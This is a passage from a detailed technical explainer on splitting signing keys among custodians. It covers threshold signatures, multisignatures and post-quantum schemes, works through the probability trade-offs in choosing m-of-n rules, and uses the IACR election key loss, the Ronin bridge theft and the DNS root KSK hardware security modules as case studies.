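Suppose the five holders draw the numbers 3, 9, 1, 10 and 5, and each shares out their number using their own polynomial. The private key is the sum of the five numbers, 28, or 11 modulo 17, but nobody ever computes it. Each holder also publishes their polynomial's disguised coefficients for Feldman's test. The disguised versions of the five numbers are 100, 76, 8, 93 and 14, and their product modulo 103 is the public key, 23.

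Besides testing their points, the holders must check that each participant has published the right number of coefficients, which is exactly three for a threshold of three. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), a disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a flaw in this step that affected several implementations of FROST and related protocols. It allowed one malicious participant to secretly raise the threshold. If four holders use polynomials of degree two and the fifth uses one of degree three, the sum has degree three, and signing takes four shares instead of three. With degree five, signing would take six shares, more than the five that exist. Every point still passes Feldman's test because it matches what its dealer published. An operator of a signing root could also catch the problem by making a test signature before distributing the trust anchor.

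Trail of Bits also reported a worse flaw in *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021). In six related code libraries, including one from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a participant could steal other people's secret keys by registering under a malicious holder number. The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, so software has to reject zero and any number that equals zero modulo p. Both flaws were in the software's input checks, and the underlying mathematics was sound.

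### Counting separate signatures

Multisignatures avoid secret sharing by giving each custodian a complete key pair. Each custodian signs separately. The verifier holds all n public keys and accepts a message if it has valid signatures under at least m of them.

The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for protecting software updates, works this way. The program that installs updates comes with a root file that lists the root's public keys and how many of them must sign, along with the keys for lesser jobs such as signing individual releases. Sigstore, a public service for signing open-source software, distributes its keys through a TUF root. That root began in 2021 with five keyholders, any three of whom could sign.

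Suppose version 4 of a root file lists keys A to E with a threshold of three, and the owner of E leaves. The remaining custodians write version 5, which replaces E with F. An updater accepts version 5 only if it has signatures from at least three of the keys listed in version 4 and at least three of those listed in version 5. Signatures from A, B and C satisfy both conditions. An updater that has been offline for years fetches the versions in order and checks each against the one before. Updaters must count distinct keys instead of signatures, or one custodian could meet the threshold by signing three times.

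Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* applies the same rule to small devices with little memory. The bootloader, the program that starts the device, counts the maintainers' signatures before it installs new firmware. The maintainers freeze the release, build it in a repeatable way and sign it independently, so each can compare the file with the source code before approving it. Tolkachev acknowledges that on the microcontroller in the demonstration, malicious firmware that got past the quorum once could overwrite the bootloader and its list of keys.

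### Recombination, threshold signatures and multisignatures compared

| | Recombined shares | Threshold signature | Multisignature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the key ever whole? | Yes, on the recombining machine each time it signs | Not during signing; during setup only if there is a dealer | There is no common key, but each custodian has a whole key of their own |
| Can outsiders identify the signers? | No, only if the operator keeps records | Not from the signature; the coordinator can record who took part | Yes, each signature matches one listed key |
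| What must the verifier support? | One ordinary public key | One ordinary public key | A list of keys, a threshold and a way to update both |
| How does the operator replace a custodian? | Issue new shares and destroy the old ones | Issue new shares and destroy the old ones, without assembling the key | Publish a new list, signed by enough of the old keys |

The choice between multisignatures and threshold signatures often depends on what the verifier can check. A DNS resolver accepts the root's key set if it finds one valid signature from a trusted key, and it has no way to require several. Multisignatures at the DNS root would therefore require new software on resolvers around the world. A threshold signature would have the same form as the signatures resolvers check today.

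Multisignatures suit systems whose operator also controls the verifiers, such as software updates. They record who approved what, and custodians can use ordinary equipment. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, notes that commodity HSMs can make ordinary signatures but not the partial ones that threshold schemes require. However, a stolen key remains useful to the thief until every verifier has the new list of accepted keys. With a threshold signature, the holders would only need to refresh their shares.

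### Post-quantum threshold signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and Schnorr signatures. Porechna cites a US executive order from June 2026 that gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand such a machine. NIST has standardized two of these, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, but only for a single signer. De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026) surveyed post-quantum signatures in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* and found few threshold versions. Those that exist are often less practical than FROST or threshold RSA because their keys and signatures are larger or signing takes longer.

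NIST is collecting proposals for threshold schemes of all kinds. It published the final text of its call in January 2026, and teams must submit a preview before a full package. NIST received 26 previews in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third, which ended in October. The previews include FROST and at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA. As of 20 November, NIST had not set a deadline for the full packages. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) expect public analysis to lead to a report on the submissions. The report may recommend further steps, but the call will not directly produce a standard.

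ML-DSA is harder to share among signers than Schnorr, although its response has the same form, a nonce plus the challenge times the key. Its security depends on certain numbers staying small, so the signer discards any attempt whose numbers are too large or would leak information about the key, and tries again. A single signer can do this privately, but a group must decide whether to discard an attempt before anyone sees it. Shamir's weights add to the difficulty because they can be fractions. In the earlier example, 3/8 became 11 modulo 17, and with a large modulus such a fraction can become a huge number that turns a small share into a large one.

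In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues avoid Shamir's weights by using the older method of giving each person several components, which the holders simply add up. Each signer discards their own unsuitable attempts before anyone else sees them. The signatures pass standard ML-DSA verification, and the holders can either generate a key together or divide an existing one. Each signer exchanges between 21 kilobytes and about one megabyte per signature on average. The scheme is practical for up to about six people. A 3-of-5 arrangement needs 10 components, but an 11-of-20 one would need 184,756.

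For larger groups, *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) uses secure multiparty computation, a general technique for computing on data that stays divided. This works for any number of signers if most of them are honest, but it takes 16 to 29 rounds of messages, according to *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026). That many rounds would be slow for a busy web service but hardly noticeable in a quarterly ceremony.

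Kao and Chang designed TALUS to support any number of signers with only two rounds. In July 2026, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that anyone who listened to the key generation could compute every key share. The holders published disguised values, as in Feldman's test, but here the disguise was only a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve directly. Niot is a co-author of the rival scheme by Celi and colleagues. In August, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) showed how to break a later version. An attacker who controlled the coordinator and m − 1 holders could make two groups answer different challenges with the same nonce, then subtract one answer from the other, much as in the nonce-reuse example above.

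A revised version of TALUS also limits each key to about 16,000 signatures, because every signature leaks a little about the key. A root that signs a few dozen times a year would never reach that limit. A better reason not to entrust a signing root to TALUS yet is that it was broken twice in little more than a month.

SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which have no arithmetic structure that would let signers combine partial results into a signature. Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas (2026), in *Black-Box Threshold Signing of Hash-Based Signatures is Impossible*, proved that if most signers may be malicious, the group must jointly compute the hash function itself, which is computationally demanding. They argue against adopting SLH-DSA where threshold signing may be necessary.

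A trusted dealer can reduce some of the work of threshold signing for older hash-based schemes, in which every signature uses up a one-time key. In *Haystack*, Kelsey, Lucks and Lang (2026) have the dealer prepare several gigabytes of shared data in advance, after which signing is very efficient. Their method suits arrangements with fewer than about 100 possible signing groups, so it would work for any three of seven signers, which makes 35 groups.

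### Threshold approval with ordinary signatures

Porechna, of the digital-asset company EternaX Labs, proposes applying the threshold to the approval and leaving the signature algorithm unchanged. Each custodian signs the request with an ordinary key, which can use any algorithm. The custodians also jointly produce a seal, k₁x + k₂, where x is a hash of the request and the coefficients k₁ and k₂ are secrets they hold as Shamir shares. Each custodian computes the formula with their own shares, and any m of the results determine the seal.

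To prove that a result is genuine, the custodian reveals the two shares that produced it, and the verifier compares them with commitments from the setup. Each pair of coefficients therefore works only once, so the custodians prepare thousands of pairs in advance. A thief with m signing keys but no shares cannot approve a new request, unless custodians have already revealed shares of a pair in an unfinished approval. The extra protection also depends on storing the shares apart from the signing keys, since a thief who breaks into m computers that store both gets everything needed to approve a request.

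The seal is not a signature, and existing verifiers would not recognize it. Porechna's solution for such cases is an HSM that checks the approvals and the seal, then signs with a master key. Ordinary verifiers can check this signature, but the whole master key is again in a single device.

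## Choosing m and n

Whichever method combines the shares or signatures, custodians can misuse the key if at least m of the n are dishonest, and cannot use it if more than n − m are unavailable. Raising m makes misuse less likely but loss of access more likely. Adding custodians without raising m does the reverse, because each new custodian can stand in for an absent one but could also collude with dishonest ones.

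### The two sums

Let p be the chance that any one holder turns dishonest during some period, and q the chance that they become unavailable. Dishonest holders here include those whom somebody has bribed, threatened or burgled. Unavailable ones may have died, lost their share or refused to take part. If the holders fail independently of one another, both chances are binomial sums:

misuse = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from m to n

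unavailability = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − m + 1 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. With a 2-of-3 rule, for example, misuse requires either exactly two dishonest holders, which can happen in three ways, or three. If p = 0.05, the chance of misuse is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

The table uses p = 0.05 and q = 0.1. Both numbers are invented and probably too high for carefully chosen custodians, but they make the differences easy to see. If one person held the whole key, the chance of misuse would be 0.05 and the chance of unavailability would be 0.1.

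| Rule | Holders who can act | Holders who can block | Chance of misuse | Chance of unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.000125 | 0.271 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.00725 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 0.0038 | 0.00018 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 0.000006 | 0.026 |

The 3-of-3 rule reduces the chance of misuse to 1 in 8,000, but it is nearly three times as likely as a single keeper to leave the key unusable. Compared with 3-of-3, a 2-of-3 rule makes the key about ten times less likely to be unusable and 58 times more likely to be misused, though both risks are still lower than with a single keeper.

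Going from 3-of-3 to 3-of-7 means that four people can be missing, and the chance of unavailability falls to about one in 5,700. Misuse becomes 30 times more likely, since a corrupt trio can now form in 35 ways instead of one. Raising the threshold from three to five in the same group of seven makes misuse about 600 times less likely and unavailability about 150 times more likely. (The DNS root uses both rules, 3-of-7 to activate the KSK and 5-of-7 to recover a backup.)

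The 5-of-7 rule has almost the same chance of unavailability as 2-of-3, but misuse is 1,200 times less likely. A larger group can therefore protect much better against dishonesty without giving up availability. However, 5-of-7 requires the operator to recruit, train and bring together four more custodians.

These chances apply to a single period. Suppose q is the chance per year of losing a share for good. If the operator of a 5-of-7 scheme replaces missing shares at the end of every year, the chance of losing the key within five years is about 12 percent. If nobody replaces missing shares, each holder has a 41 percent chance of having lost their share by then, and the chance of losing the key is about 60 percent. Regular checks that the holders still have working shares can matter more than the choice between two reasonable thresholds.

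### Majorities and minorities

An operator who distrusts such probabilities can instead choose m and n by counting the dishonest and absent holders the scheme must tolerate. m must be at least t + 1 to withstand t dishonest holders, and n must be at least t + l + 1 to survive the absence of l others as well.

Shamir recommended n = 2m − 1, which gives equal protection against loss and theft. With 4-of-7, if a fire destroyed three shares and thieves copied three of the remaining four, the owner could still recover the key but the thieves could not. Under the table's assumptions, 4-of-7 has a 0.00019 chance of misuse and a 0.0027 chance of unavailability.

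Shamir also considered groups whose members distrust each other and have conflicting interests. If everyone must consent, any one member can stop the group from acting. With a suitable m and n, any majority of at least m members can act, and any minority of at least n − m + 1 members can block an action.

Under 5-of-7, three holders can block a signature they think is wrong, but the same three could also refuse to sign until their demands are met. Under 3-of-7, blocking takes five people, so three can sign over the objections of the other four. Two separate trios could also sign contradictory statements without knowing about each other, which is possible whenever m is no more than half of n. In Shamir's recommended case, any two groups large enough to sign have at least one member in common.

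### The 2025 IACR election

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs several of the field's leading conferences, lost the result of its leadership election because of a 3-of-3 rule. The key was used to decrypt votes, but the same m-of-n arithmetic applies to signing keys.

Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that voting for three directors and four officers ran from 17 October to 16 November. The IACR used Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts each ballot in the voter's browser. Its *About the Helios System* explains that the encrypted ballots can be added up without decrypting them, and the trustees then decrypt only the total. Anyone can check the addition and the decryption.

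The trustees were the members of the election committee, whom the IACR (2025) listed in its August board minutes as Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Moti Yung and Dario Fiore. In Helios, each trustee generates a key pair, and the software combines the public keys into one key for encrypting the ballots. Decryption requires all the private keys. After the vote closed, two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but Yung had lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the total stored on the server.

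The IACR attributed the loss to "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. It voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. For the new election, the IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees clearer written instructions.

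The announcement also explained that the original rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or the contents of individual votes. Outsiders can check the count, so colluding trustees mainly threatened ballot secrecy. heise online's *WTF* remarked that cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

That was a defensible judgment for an election. The IACR had to hold another month of voting because of the lost key, but nobody can make a vote secret again after someone has read it. The operator of a signing root may not be able to start over as the IACR did, so it has more reason to fear losing a key.

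The 3-of-3 rule had probably also looked reliable. The IACR (2022) had published the results of an earlier Helios election, with 645 votes, in the normal way. If each trustee had a 10 percent chance of losing their key, more than a quarter of such elections would fail. If the chance were 2 percent, about 6 percent would fail, or one in 17. At that rate, an organization that holds one election a year could easily go a decade without a failure and assume the rule is safe.

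The new rule allows the collusion that the old one prevented. Readers raised this objection in comments on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), and one suggested 3-of-5 instead, which would have required two more trustees. Withstanding two colluders and surviving one lost key takes at least four trustees, so no rule for three can do both. On the table's assumptions, 3-of-5 would have a 0.0012 chance of misuse and a 0.0086 chance of unavailability, which are about a sixth and less than a third of the respective figures for 2-of-3.

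Helios did not offer a choice of m, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever featuring a voting-systems specialist. The speakers also warned that threshold keys are harder to set up.

A small group can get much the same effect as threshold secret sharing by copying whole keys. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe three trustees around a table who each give a copy of their private key to the person on their left, so that any two of them have all three keys.

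Benaloh and colleagues also point out that requiring every key gives the organizer and the technology supplier a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys as a precaution, because the public is likely to blame them if a volunteer loses one. An organizer who does this has secretly turned a 3-of-3 rule into 1-of-1. A threshold that tolerates a few losses removes much of the temptation.

### When custodians fail together

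Both sums assume that holders fail independently, but real custodians have things in common. October minutes from the IACR (2025) list all three election trustees, and Abdalla, as members of the same board. Holders elsewhere may share an employer or software supplier, be subject to the same courts, or depend on the same flights.

A single event can make all the holders unavailable. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that such an event stops all seven from traveling, as closed borders could have done in 2020. The chance of unavailability under 3-of-7 is then at least 1 percent, more than 50 times the figure in the table. Adding holders who depend on the same flights would not lower that minimum.

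Shared equipment can also defeat a threshold. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, that divided the decryption key among local citizens, who used devices and software that officials had given them. Each device opened only with its trustee's fingerprint, but afterwards the devices went into safes that the election administrator controlled, along with thumb drives holding backup copies of the keys. One official therefore had custody of all the devices and backups, even though the scheme required several trustees.

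The voting system run by Swiss Post, Switzerland's postal service, has four keys on four machines, each with a different operating system, so a flaw in one system should not expose all four keys. However, the expert teams in charge of the machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post, so an order from their common employer could still expose every key.

To see how much a shared employer can matter, suppose three holders in a 5-of-7 scheme work for one company. There is a 0.05 chance that an intruder at the company gets all three shares; otherwise, the intruder gets none. There is a 0.1 chance that a court order or bankruptcy makes all three shares unavailable at once. The other four holders remain independent.

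Misuse now requires an intruder at the company and at least two dishonest people among the other four. The chance that two or more of those four are dishonest is 0.014, so the chance of misuse is 0.05 × 0.014 = 0.0007. That is more than 100 times the chance with seven independent holders.

Availability suffers too, because the key can't be used without the company's three shares. The company drops out with probability 0.1. If it doesn't, the key is still unusable when three or more of the other four keepers are missing, which adds 0.9 × 0.0037 = 0.0033. The total probability that the key is unusable is 0.103, slightly worse than with a single keeper.

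A sensible minimum rule is that no employer, country or supplier should account for m shares, or for n − m + 1. In both the 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 schemes, this limits each to two shares.

### Five of nine at Ronin

The Ronin Network, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, stayed within that limit and still lost a very large sum. Players moved cryptocurrency in and out through a bridge, a 5-of-9 multisignature that released deposits when five of the network's nine validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, had signed. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators, one too few to approve a withdrawal.

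Ronin's *Back to Building* traces the theft to one Sky Mavis employee who fell for a targeted phishing attack. From there the attackers got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators. The fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organization associated with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, the DAO had allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it to get the fifth signature.

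On 23 March 2022, the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization.

If nine independent validators each had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least five being compromised would be about one in 30,000. If four of them belong to one company and are compromised together, the chance is one in 88. Once that company can also sign for a fifth, it is one in 20, the same as for a single key. The list of validators was the same in December 2021 as in October, so an audit of the list alone would have missed the change. Auditors also have to check who can obtain each signature, including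 through temporary permissions.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators failed to keep up with the network. After the theft, the company raised it to eight. The higher threshold protects much better against theft, but it lets any two validators block a withdrawal. If each validator were unavailable 10 percent of the time, withdrawals would be blocked about 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent under the old threshold.

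Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if an attacker has to break into more organizations to control them. If the owners of all 21 had let Sky Mavis sign for them, phishing one employee could still have given an attacker control.

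## How hardware security modules enforce a threshold

Ronin's bridge counted signatures from separate computers. A DNS resolver needs only one signature from the KSK, so at the root the counting has to happen before the key signs anything. The hardware security module (HSM) that holds the KSK does this counting. The root operator keeps KSK-2017 in Keyper HSMs, a discontinued model, and KSK-2024 in the Luna USB HSM 7, made by the French company Thales. Both models apply the 3-of-7 rule for Crypto Officers, but they enforce it differently.

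### From generation to erasure

The operator generates the KSK inside an HSM, so no ordinary computer ever holds the private key. AEP Networks' *Advanced Configurable Cryptographic Environment (ACCE) v2 FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2010) describes the process in an early Keyper model. A circuit turns electrical noise into 32 random bits every 64 milliseconds and feeds them to the random number generator. After generating an RSA key pair, the device tests it by making and verifying a signature. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), staff then announce a hash of the new public key to the witnesses, who can later check that the operator published that key as the trust anchor.

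The private key leaves the HSM only in encrypted form, for backup or transfer to another HSM. The Keyper also keeps signing keys encrypted in its main memory and holds its master keys in a small separate controller. If somebody cuts, dissolves, heats or cools the casing, or interferes with the power supply, the controller erases the master keys, which makes the signing keys unreadable.

Activating the KSK requires inserting three Crypto Officers' credentials into the device one at a time. On the Keyper, this opens a session rather than approving a particular signature. The signing keys stay available to the connected computer until somebody logs out or restarts the HSM, so the computer could request any number of signatures without anyone inserting another card. This is presumably why IANA's policy requires enough officers to stay present while the HSM is active.

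Deactivating the device also takes three credentials, or the operator can shut it down. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) gives preference to credentials not used for activation, which also tests more of them.

Operators also erase keys deliberately when they retire them. Under IANA's policy, the operator keeps a superseded KSK for 30 days and then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site. To retire an HSM, staff erase it, trigger its tamper response and check that it has reset. They may also physically destroy it. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the official page for the August ceremony in El Segundo, California, lists the destruction of two HSMs among the day's objectives.

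### What FIPS 140 tests

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels. The Keyper met level 4 of the second version, FIPS 140-2, the highest available when the operator chose it. The Luna was a candidate for level 3 of the third version, FIPS 140-3. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) compares the two sets of requirements, relying partly on a draft because the international standard that contains the final requirements is not free to reproduce.

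| | FIPS 140-2, level 4 | FIPS 140-3, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | A layer around the device detects intrusion and triggers erasure | Opening a cover or door triggers erasure; a hard, opaque coating or case resists probing |
| Extreme temperature or voltage | Built-in protection, or tests of how the device fails | The same choice |
| Private keys carried in or out by hand | Encrypted or under split knowledge | Encrypted or under split knowledge |
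| Measurements of timing or power use | No testable requirements | Review of documented defenses, optional for devices with several chips |
| Design | Formal model with informal proofs | Detailed design and low-level testing by the manufacturer |

According to ICANN, the main feature that level 3 devices lack compared with level 4 is active monitoring, which detects an intrusion even when the HSM is switched off. This monitoring needs constant power, usually from a battery. The early Keyper treats a loss of that power as tampering and must then be returned to the manufacturer. Level 4 protection destroys the keys to prevent their theft, and a flat battery has the same effect, but an operator with good backups can accept the loss.

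ICANN argued that it needed no extra safeguards for the Luna because it would respond to a break-in the same way whichever device it had. That is reasonable if somebody notices the break-in. Active monitoring would help most against an intruder who opened an HSM and put it back unnoticed. Without active monitoring, the operator depends more on its safes, seals and cameras to reveal such an attack.

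A certificate covers a particular device with particular firmware, and it can arrive late. The Luna was still under review in February 2024. At that point, ICANN planned to generate KSK-2024 on it that spring and expected the certificate before the key came into use. IANA's current policy accepts HSMs that are still under review for FIPS 140-3. It also accepts FIPS 140-2 certificates on the historical list. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to that list in September 2026.

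### Three of seven credentials

On the early Keyper, the 3-of-7 rule is an access rule and involves no secret sharing. Each card has its own 56-bit secret. The HSM generates a random number for each card and checks that the card returns it correctly encrypted. After three correct responses from different cards, the HSM goes online. The number three is a setting in the device, so altered firmware could allow signing with a single card. Shamir's proof that two shares reveal nothing does not apply, because the cards contain no shares.

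AEP Networks calculated that guessing a card's secret at the device would take more than 100 million years on average, because the connection allows at most ten attempts per second. But someone who eavesdropped on the card reader and recorded one challenge and its answer could test guesses on another machine. Since the late 1990s, specialized hardware has been able to search all 56-bit keys of this kind within days.

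The HSM derives each card's secret from a master value and the card's number. Staff can copy the master value to a second HSM so that it accepts the same cards. The Keyper exports this value as XOR components. Anyone who collected all the components and knew the derivation method could presumably imitate all seven cards, so an audit of the threshold has to cover the components too.

The Luna uses secret sharing for activation, but it splits a login secret rather than the KSK. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* explains that the HSM can divide this secret into as many as 16 pieces, each on its own USB token. When officers present their tokens, the HSM checks that each piece belongs to the right secret and has not already been presented, then recombines the pieces.

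The difference matters if a thief takes the HSM to a laboratory. Thales concedes that an attacker with unlimited resources might get past the Luna's physical protection, but says they could not decipher the extracted data without the tokens. If that is right, two stolen tokens would not help the thief. On the early Keyper, an attacker who defeated the sensors would find the master keys unencrypted in the controller and need no cards.

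Security also depends on where the pieces are recombined. In an earlier product, according to an older Thales page with the same title, a separate PIN entry device recombined them and sent the HSM only the complete secret. The HSM could not detect whether three people had contributed or a rigged PIN device had simply stored the secret from last time. According to Thales, officers using the Luna USB HSM 7 plug their tokens directly into the HSM and enter PINs on its touchscreen, so they don't have to trust a separate PIN device.

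The new hardware, the Luna, also has a drawback, because the seven officers' credentials are identical at the root operator's two facilities, on the east and west coasts of the United States. If each copy independently has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves get at least three different pieces is 0.0038 with one copy of each piece, as in the earlier table. With two copies it is 0.024, about six times as high. ICANN considered the change acceptable because each officer's physical key still opens a safe deposit box at only one facility.

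A thief would still need access to an HSM. ICANN's practice statement includes this requirement in its target for the whole arrangement, which is a less than one-in-a-million chance of finding a group able to misuse the key, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. Requiring three of seven officers would miss that target by a wide margin on its own, because the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.0038. But reaching the HSM and the credentials also takes one person from each of four staff roles, who between them open the safe room and two safes. With two people in each role, the chance that a given role includes someone dishonest is 0.0975, so the overall chance is 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or about one in three million.

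That calculation treats the staff as independent, but they generally work for ICANN or its affiliate. If there were a 5 percent chance that one event corrupted all of them, the chance of misuse would be about one in 5,300, and the outside volunteers would provide most of the protection.

### Five of seven recovery shares

The 5-of-7 threshold protects the wrapping key that encrypts the KSK's backups. This key is called the storage master key in the Keyper's documents, and the Luna's equivalent is the domain key. For the early Keyper, AEP Networks specifies an interpolating polynomial with one point per card, which is Shamir's scheme. Four shares reveal nothing about the wrapping key, regardless of the HSM's firmware.

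| | Activation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3 of 7 Crypto Officers | 5 of 7 Recovery Key Share Holders |
| How the Keyper enforces it | The device counts correct answers from cards | Shamir shares of the wrapping key |
| How the Luna enforces it | Shares of a login secret | Shares of the domain key |
| What a quorum can do | Use the KSK in an HSM that already holds it | Make backups readable in an HSM that lacks the wrapping key |
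| What else they need | Access to the HSM | Access to a backup |

The higher threshold for recovery makes sense because people who rebuild the wrapping key and have a backup could load the KSK into their own HSM and use it for years, whereas officers who misuse an active HSM can do so only during a session in a guarded room. Recovery is also rare, so the operator can wait for five people to travel. If one HSM has failed but another at the site still holds the wrapping key, staff can restore the KSK without recovery shares.

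The operator makes two complete sets of recovery shares for the Keyper and gives each holder one card from each set, so a holder with one faulty card still has their share. The holders keep the cards in bank safe deposit boxes or similar places and must prove once a year that they still have them.

The two groups' roles overlap with the Luna. ICANN planned to give every volunteer, including the Recovery Key Share Holders, a full set of credentials for both activation and recovery. Five Crypto Officers can therefore also rebuild the domain key, as the practice statement confirms. Three Recovery Key Share Holders appear to have enough tokens to activate a Luna, but they have no independent access to the room where one is kept.

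### Backups and couriers

When the operator generates a new KSK, it makes four encrypted backups, two for each of the two facilities, in addition to the copies in the working HSMs. The backups are smartcards for the Keyper and dedicated backup HSMs for the Luna.

Staff put the backups in signed, sealed and numbered tamper-evident bags before taking them out of the secure facility. IANA's policy allows only personnel with a trusted role to carry them to the other site. Under the IANA procedure, the couriers initial each package, should not travel together, and check the seals on arrival. When temporary shares of the wrapping key must also be transported, the operator divides them among several people so that no single courier can rebuild the key, and destroys the shares before the KSK comes into use.

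If the chain of custody breaks at any point, the operator must treat the KSK as compromised and never put it into operation. This applies even though the backup is encrypted, because a thief could copy it, return it and wait years for the wrapping key to leak. Nobody could prove that the backup hadn't been copied.

The operator may not publish a new KSK until all the backups have reached their destinations, so no resolver trusts the key while the backups are in transit. If a courier loses a bag, the operator has to generate another key and repeat the journey, but users notice nothing. Losing a bag once the KSK is in operation could require an emergency replacement of the trust anchor around the world, so the policy forbids taking any device that contains an operational KSK outside the secure facilities.

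### The public PIN

IANA's policy publishes a single PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard used at the DNS root. The manufacturer, AEP Networks, gives this PIN as the factory setting for new cards and advises Crypto Officers to change it. Because the root's PIN is public, anyone who has one of its cards can use the card.

A secret PIN would make a stolen card less useful, but volunteers who attend a ceremony once or twice a year might forget it, and a card with a forgotten PIN is as unusable as a lost one. A PIN would also be hard to keep secret in front of cameras and witnesses. A public PIN is therefore a defensible choice for an operator that worries about losing access, as long as the operator does not count the PIN as protection.

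The operator relies on custody of the cards instead. Each officer's card stays at the facility, in a tamper-evident bag inside a safe deposit box. Opening the box requires two keys. The officer takes one away, and the staff member who runs the ceremony keeps the other. The boxes are inside a safe, which that staff member cannot open alone because someone else knows the combination.

APNIC, the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how participants record the serial numbers of the sealed bags so that they can detect any misuse at the next ceremony. But a broken seal shows only that somebody opened a bag, and it could go unchecked for three months. By then a thief could have signed a false key set and used it. The operator also films the secure areas and logs every entry, which gives it a better chance of catching an intruder in time.

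Because there is no secret number, an officer who hands over the box key gives up everything they contribute to the threshold. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) provides for officers to send in their keys if they cannot travel in an emergency. Once three keys have arrived, the operator's staff can activate the KSK without any of the officers present. The HSM responds the same way whether three officers insert their own cards or one person inserts all three.

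### Attacks on HSMs

Some published attacks on HSMs and similar devices leave the casing untouched. One kind uses permitted commands in an unexpected order. Suppose an HSM holds a signing key and a wrapping key, and an attacker controls the connected computer during an active session.

1. The attacker asks the HSM to encrypt the signing key with the wrapping key, as it would for a backup.
2. The attacker then submits the result as if it were an ordinary encrypted message and asks the HSM to decrypt it with the same wrapping key.
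3. The HSM returns the decrypted "message", which is the private signing key.

The attack works only if the signing key is exportable and the HSM lets the key that wraps it also decrypt ordinary data. Some devices that support PKCS #11, a common command interface that ICANN also looked for in its new HSM, have allowed both. Careful configuration prevents the attack. On the early Keyper, for example, users decide when they generate a key whether it can ever be exported over the network, and officers can disable such exports entirely.

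Other attackers measure how long a device takes to sign or how much power it draws, and work out parts of the key from the variations. AEP Networks claimed no specific resistance to this for its level 4 device, but argued that the chips' parallel activity would hide the signal. Attackers can also disturb a calculation, such as by briefly changing the voltage, and derive an RSA key from the faulty signature. According to ICANN's comparison, FIPS 140-3 requires defenses against such faults only at level 4.

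Programming errors in HSM firmware have allowed connected computers to run their own code inside the device. Some certified chips have generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that let outsiders compute the private key from the public one. The trial signature after key generation would not catch this, because a weak key still produces valid signatures.

Most of these attacks require control of the connected computer or time alone with the device. The root's HSMs spend nearly all year in safes and sign at four witnessed ceremonies, so an attacker has few opportunities. A web company's HSM that answers requests around the clock is much more exposed, even if it is the same model with the same certificate.

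### What the HSM does not know about the data

Even an HSM with no flaws signs whatever data the connected computer submits during an active session. In many systems, the HSM receives only a hash, which doesn't reveal the data's contents. At the DNS root, the data starts as a file called the Key Signing Request, which contains the public keys for the next quarter. Verisign generates this file a month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

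A signing program outside the HSM checks the request by verifying that Verisign holds the private keys for the new public keys and looking for proof that links the request to the previous one. If that proof is missing, staff must confirm the request another way, such as by phone, before overriding the automatic check. A tampered version of the program could skip these steps, or display one request and submit another, and the HSM would still produce a valid signature.

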